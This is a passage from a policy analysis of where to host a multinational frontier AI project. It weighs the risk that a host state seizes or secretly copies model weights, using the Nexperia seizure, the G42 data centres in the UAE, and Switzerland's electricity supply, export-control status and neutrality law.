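American pressure may have contributed indirectly to the Dutch minister's intervention. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber found signs that Nexperia's director had changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions" without consulting his colleagues, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. If that is right, the American threat helped cause the conduct that the minister acted against, even if nobody in Washington asked him to intervene.

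### China's export stop

China retaliated on 4 October, four days after the order, by barring Nexperia's Chinese operations and their subcontractors from exporting certain products. Nexperia's site in China makes about 50 billion chips a year, according to DutchNews.nl (2025). Honda had to halt production of some cars and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers, as The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports.

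The company also split in two. Its European factories make silicon wafers, and its Chinese plants turn them into packaged chips. The Chinese units stopped following instructions from Nijmegen, and the Dutch side stopped sending them wafers. The order was meant to secure Europe's supply of chips, but within days that supply was in much greater danger. Karremans argued that doing nothing would have been worse, because Zhang would soon have moved the European production and expertise to China.

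At the start of November, the United States and China agreed that deliveries would resume as part of a wider trade deal. Karremans suspended his order on the 19th, citing China's steps to restore supplies as a sign of goodwill, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Two weeks later, he told parliament that China had not lifted its export restriction but was granting companies licences. The United States also retracted its measure, according to Business Reporter's *Dutch court orders Nexperia investigation, upholds decisions including Chinese CEO suspension*.

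Wingtech did not regain control of the company, because the court's measures remained in force. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It stressed that Wingtech's holding company still owned the shares and that the minister's order had played no role in its decision.

The dispute then moved to China, where Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in May for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). In August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan until 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). In November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no force in China, as Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's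 provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reported on 16 November.

### Who pays for a seizure

Belgium asked who would cover its losses before it would let anyone use the reserves. Its partners did not agree on terms that satisfied it and borrowed the money themselves instead. Karremans acted without first consulting the European Commission or other governments, and his published letters mention no promise from anyone to cover the cost. So far the known losses have fallen mainly on carmakers, Nexperia and Wingtech. Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) reports that Wingtech has said it could also bring a claim under an investment treaty. Such a claim could leave the Dutch state owing compensation.

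Russia also had more warning than China. The EU debated its loan in public, so Russia could threaten and sue before anyone had touched the reserves. The Dutch told China about the order only after issuing it, so China could punish the decision but not deter it. A patron that wanted an AI project's weights would prefer the Dutch procedure, in which one minister issued a binding order twelve days after the first reports.

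The earlier model can include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the host's losses. Let i be the share of the losses that the patron promises to cover and p the host's estimate of the chance that the patron will keep that promise. The host hands over the weights openly if S > (1 − pi)(V + C), where pi is p times i. Suppose, as before, that the host stands to lose 30. If the patron offers a payment of 4, pi must be above 0.87, so the host needs almost complete cover from a patron it trusts. If the payment is 20, pi need only be above a third. Belgium would have gained little directly from the loan, since the money was for Ukraine, which helps to explain why it wanted such extensive guarantees.

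Promising to indemnify the host for a secret copy would cost the patron only 9 on average at the detection rate of 0.3 used earlier, but the host could hardly rely on that promise. The host could not sue to enforce a secret agreement, and asking openly for the money would amount to confessing to the deal.

The members can use the same tool against a patron by promising to compensate the host for anything it suffers by refusing that patron. Unlike the patron, they could put the promise in a public treaty. Belgium's conditions show that the treaty would need to specify the amount, each member's share and a source of ready cash, because a promise of solidarity would not help a host whose electricity supplier had just cut it off.

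### What a patron might ask of an AI host

If a patron openly asked for the project's weights, a host that followed Belgium's example would ask for written guarantees and argue about them for months. The members would hear of the request and could make a better offer or move the machines. This good outcome for the members depends on the patron failing to offer full cover, and a great power might value an AI system enough to offer it.

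The patron might also start with a smaller request. The EU took the profits from Russia's reserves for well over a year before it considered lending out the cash, because taking the income seemed less drastic than using the reserves themselves. An AI host could similarly let a patron use the model, or some of its computing time, without handing over the weights. The host could claim that it gave nothing away, and the patron would still gain much of what it wanted. The treaty should therefore treat unauthorised use as a breach in its own right.

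In the Nexperia case, Washington made another kind of demand, tying the company's access to trade to the removal of its Chinese chief executive. A joint AI project would rely on American-designed chips, so American officials could tell the host that deliveries would stop unless staff from a particular member state left. The host could then use an emergency law to remove them and say, perhaps sincerely, that it was protecting the project.

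A headquarters agreement would protect the project much better than Nexperia was protected as an ordinary company, but only if it clearly overrode laws like the Dutch act. That act had gone unused for 73 years, so members who checked only the laws a host normally applied would have missed it.

The patron could also change its mind. The United States and China settled part of their dispute over Nexperia within five weeks of the Dutch order, but the Dutch company was still fighting its Chinese units a year later. A host that handed over an AI project to please Washington could likewise be left with angry partners and a ruined reputation after Washington reached an agreement with Beijing.

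China's export stop worked because Nexperia needed plants that the Dutch government could not control. The members of an AI project could get similar leverage by dividing the decryption key, as Forethought proposes, or by controlling essential equipment from abroad. They would have to use that leverage before the host released the weights.

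## AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is filling one of the largest data-centre projects outside the United States with American AI chips, although the company leading the project used to rely on Chinese equipment. This is the nearest existing case of frontier AI hardware in a small state courted by two great powers. But the UAE is not neutral in the Swiss sense. It hosts American troops and flew dozens of airstrikes against Iran in 2026, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The project is not a joint one either, since an Emirati company and its American partners are building the site and Washington sets most of the conditions.

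### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE-US AI Campus was unveiled in May 2025, during Donald Trump's visit to the country. It was planned as a 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts of data centres. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* puts the cost of the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, at $30 billion.

The Emirati AI company G42 is building Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. An outsider would therefore struggle to tell a decision by the company from a decision by the state. If someone at G42 copied a partner's technology, the government would be responsible for investigating a company controlled by one of its own senior members.

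The UAE has committed a lot of money to the electricity supply. At full load, the campus's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much power as all the country's data centres use today, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The whole campus would add about a quarter to national electricity consumption. State-backed companies are building a $980 million gas-fired plant specifically for data centres and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project. Like the UN building that Austria paid for, these plants give the guests some leverage, because the host needs customers for the electricity.

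Much less capacity is running than the plans suggest. In August 2026 an executive at Khazna Data Centers, which is putting up the buildings, said two 100-megawatt halls had been enclosed within about a year of the announcement and that equipment was being installed. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) quotes him as saying customers would get their capacity in 2026. Officials quoted in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) promised 500 megawatts by the end of 2026, but most accounts give 200. In late October The National still listed the first 200 megawatts as expected, called progress unclear and said everything beyond the first phase existed only as plans.

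The chips have also arrived slowly. The 2025 agreement envisaged up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. Of these, 400,000 would go to projects that American firms manage in the UAE and 100,000 directly to G42. The first American licence, in October 2025, did not cover G42. In November Washington approved tens of thousands of chips for G42 and the Saudi company Humain. The UAE's ambassador in Washington announced the first delivery on 8 May 2026, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026), but did not say how many chips had arrived.

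### What Washington asked for

American concern about G42 became public in November 2023. Fortune (2023) relayed a New York Times report that the Biden administration had pressed the company to cut its ties with Chinese firms such as Huawei, which supplied its technology infrastructure. Within weeks G42 said it would use American hardware. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, explained that "we cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2023).

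Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, after what it called close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed the deal because it pushed out Huawei. CoinGape's *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* puts the investment at $1.5 billion and says it came with a board seat. It also says that G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, the same year.

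G42 said the Huawei equipment it removed was worth about $150 million. It also accepted an American demand for an outside auditor, according to SBS's *미 CIA, 'AI 패권' 작전…UAE 기업의 '중국 유착 의혹' 비밀조사*, a Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. A Russian-language summary of the same investigation, NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ*, adds that G42 let the American side check its data centres and staff. The host's own company thus promised to let foreigners in, whereas the host in Vienna had promised to stay out of its guest's building.

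In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration set up a framework for supplying the UAE with Nvidia chips. Under Trump's agreement that May, the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. The November 2025 approval depended on further security assurances and a "Regulated Technology Environment" under joint oversight, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026).

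The terms became much more generous on 10 July 2026. The new export rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets three groups receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces.
- G42 and its cloud division, Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Amazon, and their subsidiaries.

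Other buyers still need a licence or separate approval, and the usual US restrictions on dangerous users and uses apply. The US Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE.

These terms deal mainly with who may own and use the chips. The export rule does not mention model weights, and the public descriptions of the Regulated Technology Environment do not specify who may enter the machine halls or whose staff will run them. The partners have not said whether OpenAI will keep its newest weights in Abu Dhabi, though it would probably have to keep some there. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the first phase will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. If the campus runs those models itself, rather than passing questions to data centres elsewhere, its chips will hold the weights in readable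 form.

### Reports of leaks to China

G42 has said that it did business with China. Company records show that Pegasus, a firm connected with Peng Xiao, opened a Chinese subsidiary in 2015 with him as executive director, according to The Wire China. Pegasus signed an agreement with Huawei two years later. Technology could reach China through such ties, but they do not show that any secrets were transferred.

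In 2023, American officials feared that G42 could become a conduit for advanced technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government, and Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoon, according to The Decoder. The officials spoke to the New York Times anonymously and did not publish the intelligence behind their fears.

The most serious allegation appeared in the Financial Times in October 2025. According to Middle East Eye, the newspaper reported that American agencies had learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The technology reportedly included software to optimise the missiles' flight. It was unclear whether G42 knew about the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. The Indian article *Big Expose* says the report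 relied on six people familiar with the matter, though only two were cited for the transfer to Huawei. All six may have been describing the same intelligence, which nobody outside government can check.

It also matters whose technology it was. A report by the minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee calls it American, though the report is critical of the Trump administration and relies heavily on the press. Middle East Eye describes it as G42's. If it was G42's own software, the company sold something dangerous but did not steal from a partner, so the case is more like Moldova selling its own aircraft than a host betraying a joint project.

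Politico's reporting of July 2026 has a firmer basis, because its journalists examined internal Commerce Department reports and memos. Kayhan's *U.S. Barters Advanced Chips for UAE’s Role in Terrorist War on Iran* quotes American officials calling the UAE "the primary diversion point for sensitive U.S. technologies" in the region. The documents also warned that outsiders could get into unsecured systems that G42 used. Kayhan is a hard-line Iranian newspaper with a strong motive to embarrass the UAE, but a Russian summary, Mail.ru's *Politico*, gives much the same account. Mail.ru says G42 uses Huawei equipment, while Kayhan refers to an earlier dependence on Huawei, which fits better with G42's claim to have removed the equipment. In both accounts, the documents assess a risk and do not record a particular theft.

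The Wall Street Journal's investigation, also from July 2026, is about whether G42 kept its promises. The CIA sent a senior officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess whether Washington could trust Sheikh Tahnoon and G42. Some American officials later asked him to investigate signs that the company was still in contact with Chinese state firms. According to SBS, he reported that junior employees might have been acting on their own, and that the contacts did not prove Peng Xiao had broken his word. His critics thought he had grown too close to the Emiratis. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path* says that when intelligence pointed to a problem, he hinted at it to Emirati officials so that they could deal with it. The hints may have ended some of the contacts, but they also revealed to the people under investigation what the Americans could see.

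The replies do not settle the matter. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times argued that American spies had found nothing beyond normal business and that national security was a pretext for unfair competition, but it did not address the missile report. Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, had dismissed some commentary on the new export rule as "inaccurate".

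None of these reports describes anyone copying model weights in the UAE. That is only mildly reassuring, because the first chips under the 2025 agreement arrived in May 2026 and there may have been few frontier weights in the country to copy.

### Does dependence keep the host in line?

Supporters of the project can reply that the UAE needs the United States too much to betray it. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) notes that the chips and much of the software that runs on them are American. No rival matches Nvidia's best chips for training, and AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approvals. The UAE also has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States, which Washington could freeze, as the EU froze Russia's reserves.

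Events in 2023 and 2024 support this argument. G42 gave up Chinese suppliers, equipment and a valuable shareholding when it faced losing American chips. No other case considered so far shows a supplier changing a host's behaviour so much without force. But an inspector could see these changes or an auditor could trace them. Washington found it much harder to establish whether the contacts with Chinese state firms had ended, and a secret copy of a file would be even harder to find.

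The penalties for misconduct have been mild. American officials learned of the alleged missile transfer in 2022 and debated how it should affect cooperation with the UAE, yet within four years the country had better access to American technology than ever. Commerce Department staff advised against relaxing the controls in 2025. According to Mail.ru, senior officials ignored the advice, and one former employee said the decision had seemed settled in advance.

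The United States had other reasons to relax its export controls. The export rule credits the UAE with advancing American interests in the war against Iran, and the UAE has promised to invest another $1.4 trillion in the United States. Shortly before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others also agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest, which the White House denies. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, thought it unclear what the United States had got in return for relaxing the controls. A host that is useful enough to its patron in other ways can expect the patron to overlook many of its concerns about the host.

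Enforcement has been uneven elsewhere as well. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, four former officials alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. They spoke anonymously, but public records confirm one of their complaints, that a year passed without additions to the American trade blacklist. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Even 290,000 chips would give a Chinese buyer of stolen weights plenty of hardware to run them.

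The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chip sales abroad in November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a new rule restricting sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requiring licences for five more countries. Ten days later, The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported on efforts to stop Chinese access through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A halt like this makes the threat to withhold chips more believable, but it also hurts customers that followed the rules. If hosts expect to lose their chips even when they comply, they have less reason to do so.

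Unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise, G42's access to chips without a licence will lapse in April 2027, and if it has not become an American company by then, it will have to apply for renewal. American export lawyers and other specialists interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such a condition and did not know how a company would meet it. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American firms. A sale would secure its access to chips, but the UAE would lose control of the company it built to become an AI power.

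The deadline gives Washington influence as long as G42 hopes for renewal. If G42 came to expect a refusal, the future value of being a host (V in the earlier model) would fall, and by then G42 might already have a large stock of working chips.

### Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres

The war began in February 2026. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to Reuters. AWS itself said drones had directly struck both Emirati sites, damaging the buildings and disrupting their power supply.

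AWS said in September that, because of the damage, it could not restore access to data and resources held only in one of its UAE zones. The Khazna executive said all of his company's existing data centres had kept running, but he was also trying to reassure customers.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and appeared to show its location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities across the region could be targets if the fighting resumed.

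The UAE intercepted hundreds of missiles, but a single drone that gets through can damage a data centre, because the building is large and its equipment is delicate. A smaller or poorer host would probably do worse, unless it was much further from the war.

A neutral host might also give an enemy fewer reasons to attack, because it would have no American base beside the data centre and would not have joined the bombing. But that protection would be incomplete, because Iran considered American-linked technology a target as well as armies. This danger is much closer to what William Rappard feared for Geneva than to anything that happened to CERN. If one member of a joint project went to war, its opponent might see the project's machines as that member's property wherever they stood.

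The UAE is reconsidering the design of the campus, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review. The UAE's ambassador had already promised at a conference in May to "harden what needs hardening", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

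Spreading the machines across several sites would limit the damage from a single strike, but it would slow training, give thieves more sites to try, and require more grid connections, backup generators and cooling systems. Putting a joint project's machines inside a single mountain would avoid the extra sites, but the host's soldiers could close the entrance to the other members as easily as to an enemy.

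A missile strike would destroy machines and delay the project, but it would not give the attacker a copy of the weights, and the members could resume work elsewhere if they had a backup abroad. Members that fear a rival getting the model more than they fear losing the site might therefore prefer a host within range of an enemy to one with weak controls on copying.

The attacks have also hurt the Gulf states' reputation. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, called the war an "economic earthquake" for countries that had long marketed themselves as safe havens. A host can therefore lose part of its reputation when someone else attacks it, which leaves it with less reputation to protect.

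### If one great power supplies the host

The United States supplies the chips and much of the software in Abu Dhabi, and its main worry is that technology will reach China. A joint project would probably have to buy from the same suppliers. If the United States were a member, its power to stop deliveries would help protect the other members against a sale to China by the host. Otherwise, the members would rely on an outside government to punish the host, and that government might itself be asking for the model weights.

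The members could ask the supplier to commit to stop delivering chips if an independent panel found that the host had leaked the weights. This would make it harder for the host to persuade the supplier to overlook a leak by offering investment or military help. A supplier that is a great power might refuse to give up its discretion, since it uses chip exports to pursue many other aims. But any members that are important to chip production would have some bargaining power.

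An American company might keep close control of its own halls in Abu Dhabi, but G42 could get up to 100,000 advanced chips a year and run a stolen model on them. G42 also has engineers, and the armed forces can buy chips without a licence. The UAE therefore has a much higher own-use value than the small host in the earlier example, and it might gain from copying a model even without a Chinese buyer. Members of a joint project would be safer with a host that had few advanced chips outside the project. They could also insist that no company controlled by the host's security officials operate the site.

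## Switzerland as a candidate host today

Switzerland comes closest to the host that the original argument describes. It belongs to no alliance, has no foreign bases and has far fewer advanced chips than G42 hopes to buy. It could perhaps power a site as large as today's biggest, but Belfield projects a 5-gigawatt site, which would use most of the country's electricity.

### Electricity

Swiss consumers used 58.0 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 58.0 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025, according to the Swiss government's *Slight rise in energy consumption in 2025* (2026). The electricity a data centre would use in a year at full power is its power multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year.

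The largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 was Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing hardware can draw about 946 megawatts. By November a site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts. Belfield's 5 gigawatts is for a training run of about 10²⁹ operations. The sums, with Colossus 2 rounded to 950 megawatts, are:

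- 950 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 8.3 TWh, and 8.3 ÷ 58.0 = 14 per cent of Swiss consumption.
- 5,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 43.8 TWh, and 43.8 ÷ 58.0 = 76 per cent.

The first figure is too low for a whole site because Epoch AI's estimate leaves out cooling. To include it, Epoch AI multiplies by about 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. That would bring the smaller site to between 10.0 and 11.7 TWh, or 17 to 20 per cent of Swiss consumption. Belfield's figure is for the whole data centre, so it presumably includes cooling already. Neither site would run at full power every hour of the year, but even at 80 per cent the larger one would need 35 TWh.

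Swiss power stations generated 67.5 TWh in 2025, 9.5 TWh more than consumers used. That surplus is slightly less than the smaller site would need, and some of it was lost in the grid or used to pump water back up to reservoirs. The surplus also varies a great deal. Generation fell by 16.7 per cent in one year, which Colombus Consulting's *The financial health of electricity generators* attributes to low hydroelectric output and a long shutdown at the Gösgen nuclear plant.

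Winter is the hardest season, because the rivers run low and Switzerland usually imports electricity, while a data centre needs as much power in January as in June. The country is planning up to 1 gigawatt of back-up gas plants, according to Enerdata, and a site like Colossus 2 could use all of that capacity. The 5-gigawatt site would need more electricity in a year than all of Switzerland's hydroelectric plants produced in 2025.

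CERN used 1.29 TWh in 2024, according to its *Energy*. That is about 2 per cent of Swiss consumption. The smaller AI site would need more than six times as much as CERN, and the larger one 34 times as much. CERN's new data centre, which opened in 2024, can supply its computers with at most 12 megawatts.

CERN also depends on France, a nuclear-armed NATO member, for most of its electricity. Its main connection is to the French high-voltage grid, and a CERN (2024) presentation describes the Swiss connection as a back-up with limited power. The data centre is on the French side of the border too.

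An AI project near Geneva could copy this arrangement by drawing most of its electricity from France. If France were a member, this would help protect the project against its host, because France could cut off most of the site's electricity within minutes if the Swiss government seized it. But France could also use a cutoff against the other members, and cutting the electricity would not stop Switzerland from keeping a copy of the weights.

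During the energy crisis, CERN cut the running time of its accelerators by 20 per cent in 2023, saving about 70 gigawatt-hours. Physicists can wait a few months for a result, but governments trying to stay ahead of a rival would be much less willing to switch off their AI project's computers for the winter, and Swiss households might resent their refusal.

The site would also have to keep growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a project that matched the record when it opened would have half the record capacity seven months later unless it expanded. Electricity use has risen more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt.

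### Permission to buy chips

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Swissinfo lists 18 exempt governments, including those of France, Germany, Ireland and Taiwan. Switzerland was in the second tier and, like Austria, would have had a quota.

Sources disagree on how many chips the Swiss quota allowed. The rule set the quota at 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. Swissinfo, citing the Swiss technology group CH++, equates this with about 16,500 chips over the whole period, but CH++'s own *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential* gives 16,500 chips a year. The yearly figure is more consistent with a calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), in which 12 million units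 equal about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that rate, 790 million units would equal about 49,000 chips over three years, or roughly 16,500 a year.

Both numbers are far too small. Colossus 1, an earlier SpaceXAI site, already had the computing power of 200,000 H100s in February 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Switzerland could have applied for a larger allocation of about 320,000 chips, but Belfield expects a frontier training run in 2030 to need tens of millions.

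Swiss officials started talks with Washington and, Swissinfo reported, pointed out that American companies such as Google use these chips heavily in their Swiss research centres. The government's economic affairs secretariat also hired the American law firm Akin Gump to lobby for full access, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*.

The quotas never took effect. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced that it would withdraw the rule and complained that the rule had demoted dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The law firm O'Melveny advised that exporters could keep shipping to Switzerland without asking permission.

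The tighter American rule on chip exports took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally cancelled the old one. Exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Switzerland is on neither list, so a Swiss data centre can normally still buy the chips without a licence.

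However, the supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Russia or another country under an American arms embargo. In a project with a million H100s, Chinese companies would reach that limit by using less than a thousandth of the total. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of such companies, so the project could not avoid it by dealing with them through a European company.

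This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, that rivals will accept a neutral site, because a project that included both the United States and China would probably need American permission to give its Chinese members what they had paid for. As the law firms describe it, the rule applies to companies and might not cover a Chinese government laboratory, but Washington could quickly extend it. Legal 500 says officials will review applications case by case, so a licence is possible. The American government would presumably grant one if it had joined the project, but it could refuse to renew the licence after a quarrel.

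The November rule also removed a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control had also covered some weights produced abroad with American technology. Other American laws might still apply, but the members of a joint project could no longer rely on this control to punish a host that passed on their weights. They would have to write a ban and a penalty into their own treaty.

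Washington has other ways to punish a careless host. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. Switzerland exports a great deal to the United States, so the Swiss government would take this threat seriously. The threat would help the members if American interests matched theirs. If Washington wanted the weights for itself, the threat would be part of T, the loss that a patron can threaten to impose on the host in the earlier model.

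### What neutrality requires in a war

The international law of neutrality dates largely from the Hague Conventions of 1907. The fifth convention covers war on land and applies to wars between states. Its main rules are fairly simple:

- The warring states may not enter neutral territory or move troops or military supplies across it.
- They may not set up a radio station there to communicate with their forces, or use one they built before the war for purely military purposes and never opened to the public.
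- The neutral state must not allow any of this to happen on its territory, and it may use force to prevent it.
- It does not have to stop private companies from selling arms to either side, or stop either side from using telegraph and telephone lines in the country.
- If it does restrict such trade or communications, it must treat both sides alike.

Neutral governments also accept that they may not supply weapons themselves to either side in a war. Switzerland takes the duty of equal treatment seriously. In 2022 it refused to let Germany send Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition to Ukraine, although Germany had bought it long before the war.

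The 1907 rules on neutrality predate AI, and they suggest two different ways to treat a model that a warring state can use from abroad. A data centre that answers questions over a network is something like a telephone exchange, which a neutral country may leave open to everyone. But if only the project's members can use the data centre, and one of them uses it to choose targets or plan attacks, it looks more like a military radio station that is closed to the public, and that member's enemy would certainly say so.

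If a member of the project went to war with a state outside it, the host could not easily claim to treat both sides alike, since only the member would have access to the model. The host could offer the enemy the same access, which the members would never accept, or cut off the member at war until the fighting ended. A great power would be reluctant to pay for a system that it would lose access to whenever it went to war.

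If two members went to war with each other, the host could keep to the rule of equal treatment by suspending both, but this would still favour whichever side had the better AI at home.

The law of neutrality could also give Switzerland a reason to enter the building. Switzerland has to prevent military use of its territory, but it cannot tell whether the model is being used for military purposes without reading the model's inputs and outputs. A headquarters agreement would normally make the premises inviolable, though the members could let Swiss inspectors in to check for military use. That would bring Swiss officials close to the weights, and a government that wanted to seize the site could claim it was enforcing neutrality.

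The best solution would be to settle the matter before a war began. The treaty could ban all military use, or it could automatically suspend the access of any member at war and have an independent panel confirm that the suspension had worked. These terms would make the project much less attractive to countries that want AI partly for defence. They also would not bind a state that had already copied the weights to its own data centres.

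None of this applies in peacetime, when most copying would probably happen. The Hague rules do not forbid a neutral state from sharing intelligence or technology with a great power then, though doing so might make other governments doubt its neutrality.

### The September 2026 vote

Swiss governments have considerable freedom in how they apply neutrality outside these rules. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland adopted most of the European Union's sanctions. The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* (2026) argues that a neutral country may join sanctions and that doing so supports the international order. But Russia said that Switzerland was no longer neutral and refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow.

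Swiss voters rejected a popular initiative, supported by the right-wing Swiss People's Party, to write stricter neutrality into the constitution. It would have barred sanctions against states at war, except those imposed by the United Nations and measures to stop others from evading sanctions. It would also have forbidden cooperation with military alliances unless someone had attacked Switzerland or was about to. According to Business Standard's *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality in constitution*, Moscow urged the Swiss to vote for it.

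On 27 September 2026, 70.15 per cent of voters and all 26 cantons rejected the initiative, on a turnout of 47.06 per cent, according to Fakti.bg's *Swiss Foreign Minister Ruled Out Rejecting Neutrality After Referendum*. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said that this was not a vote against neutrality. In The Korea Times' *Swiss voters reject tighter neutrality rules that would have curbed NATO cooperation* (2026), he adds that the government can continue to decide on sanctions case by case and to work with partners when that makes the country safer.

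This flexibility would help a project run by Western democracies, because Switzerland could accept help from NATO countries in protecting the site. The initiative might have prevented Switzerland from accepting such help. The People's Party said it had no plans for another campaign, but one of its members of parliament warned that the party would have to act again if the government adopted tougher sanctions.

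Switzerland would be a less reassuring host for a project that included China or Russia. If the EU imposed sanctions on one of the members, Switzerland might adopt them, and would then have to decide whether to freeze that member's payments or turn away its engineers. The headquarters agreement could exempt the project from sanctions. Without that exemption, Switzerland could lawfully take away a member's share of the project while believing that it was upholding international law.

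Voters may also have a say on the project itself. Switzerland can hold national votes up to four times a year, and in June 2026 voters rejected a 10-million population cap that could have made it much harder to bring in foreign researchers. Geneva's voters allowed CERN to go ahead in 1953, but an AI project could need a seventh of the country's electricity, far more than CERN required.

### The secret agreement of 1951

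In the early Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of strategic goods to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Switzerland refused to join because membership would have been incompatible with its neutrality. In 1949 it warned the Americans that if talks between the two countries became public, it would have to deny any intention of cooperating.

According to Jensen-Eriksen's *No room for neutrality?* (2019), Switzerland then introduced controls on re-exports and promised to keep its own strategic exports to Eastern Europe at about their 1949–50 level. This satisfied Britain and France, but the United States blocked many Swiss attempts to buy essential American goods until Switzerland invited a delegation to Bern.

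According to a US State Department telegram from July 1951, the American negotiator, Harold Linder, complained that the Swiss proposal would allow exports in 1951 to be twice the 1949–50 level. The Americans told the Swiss that they could not buy a horse when they could examine "only its north end", and wanted to see more of the Swiss lists before they agreed to anything.

Linder and the Swiss negotiator, Jean Hotz, agreed that same month that Switzerland would limit many strategic exports to an "essential" level. The agreement was oral, so the Swiss government could keep saying that its trade policy was its own. Jensen-Eriksen quotes the judgement that Switzerland had become "a secret member of NATO's economic warfare system".

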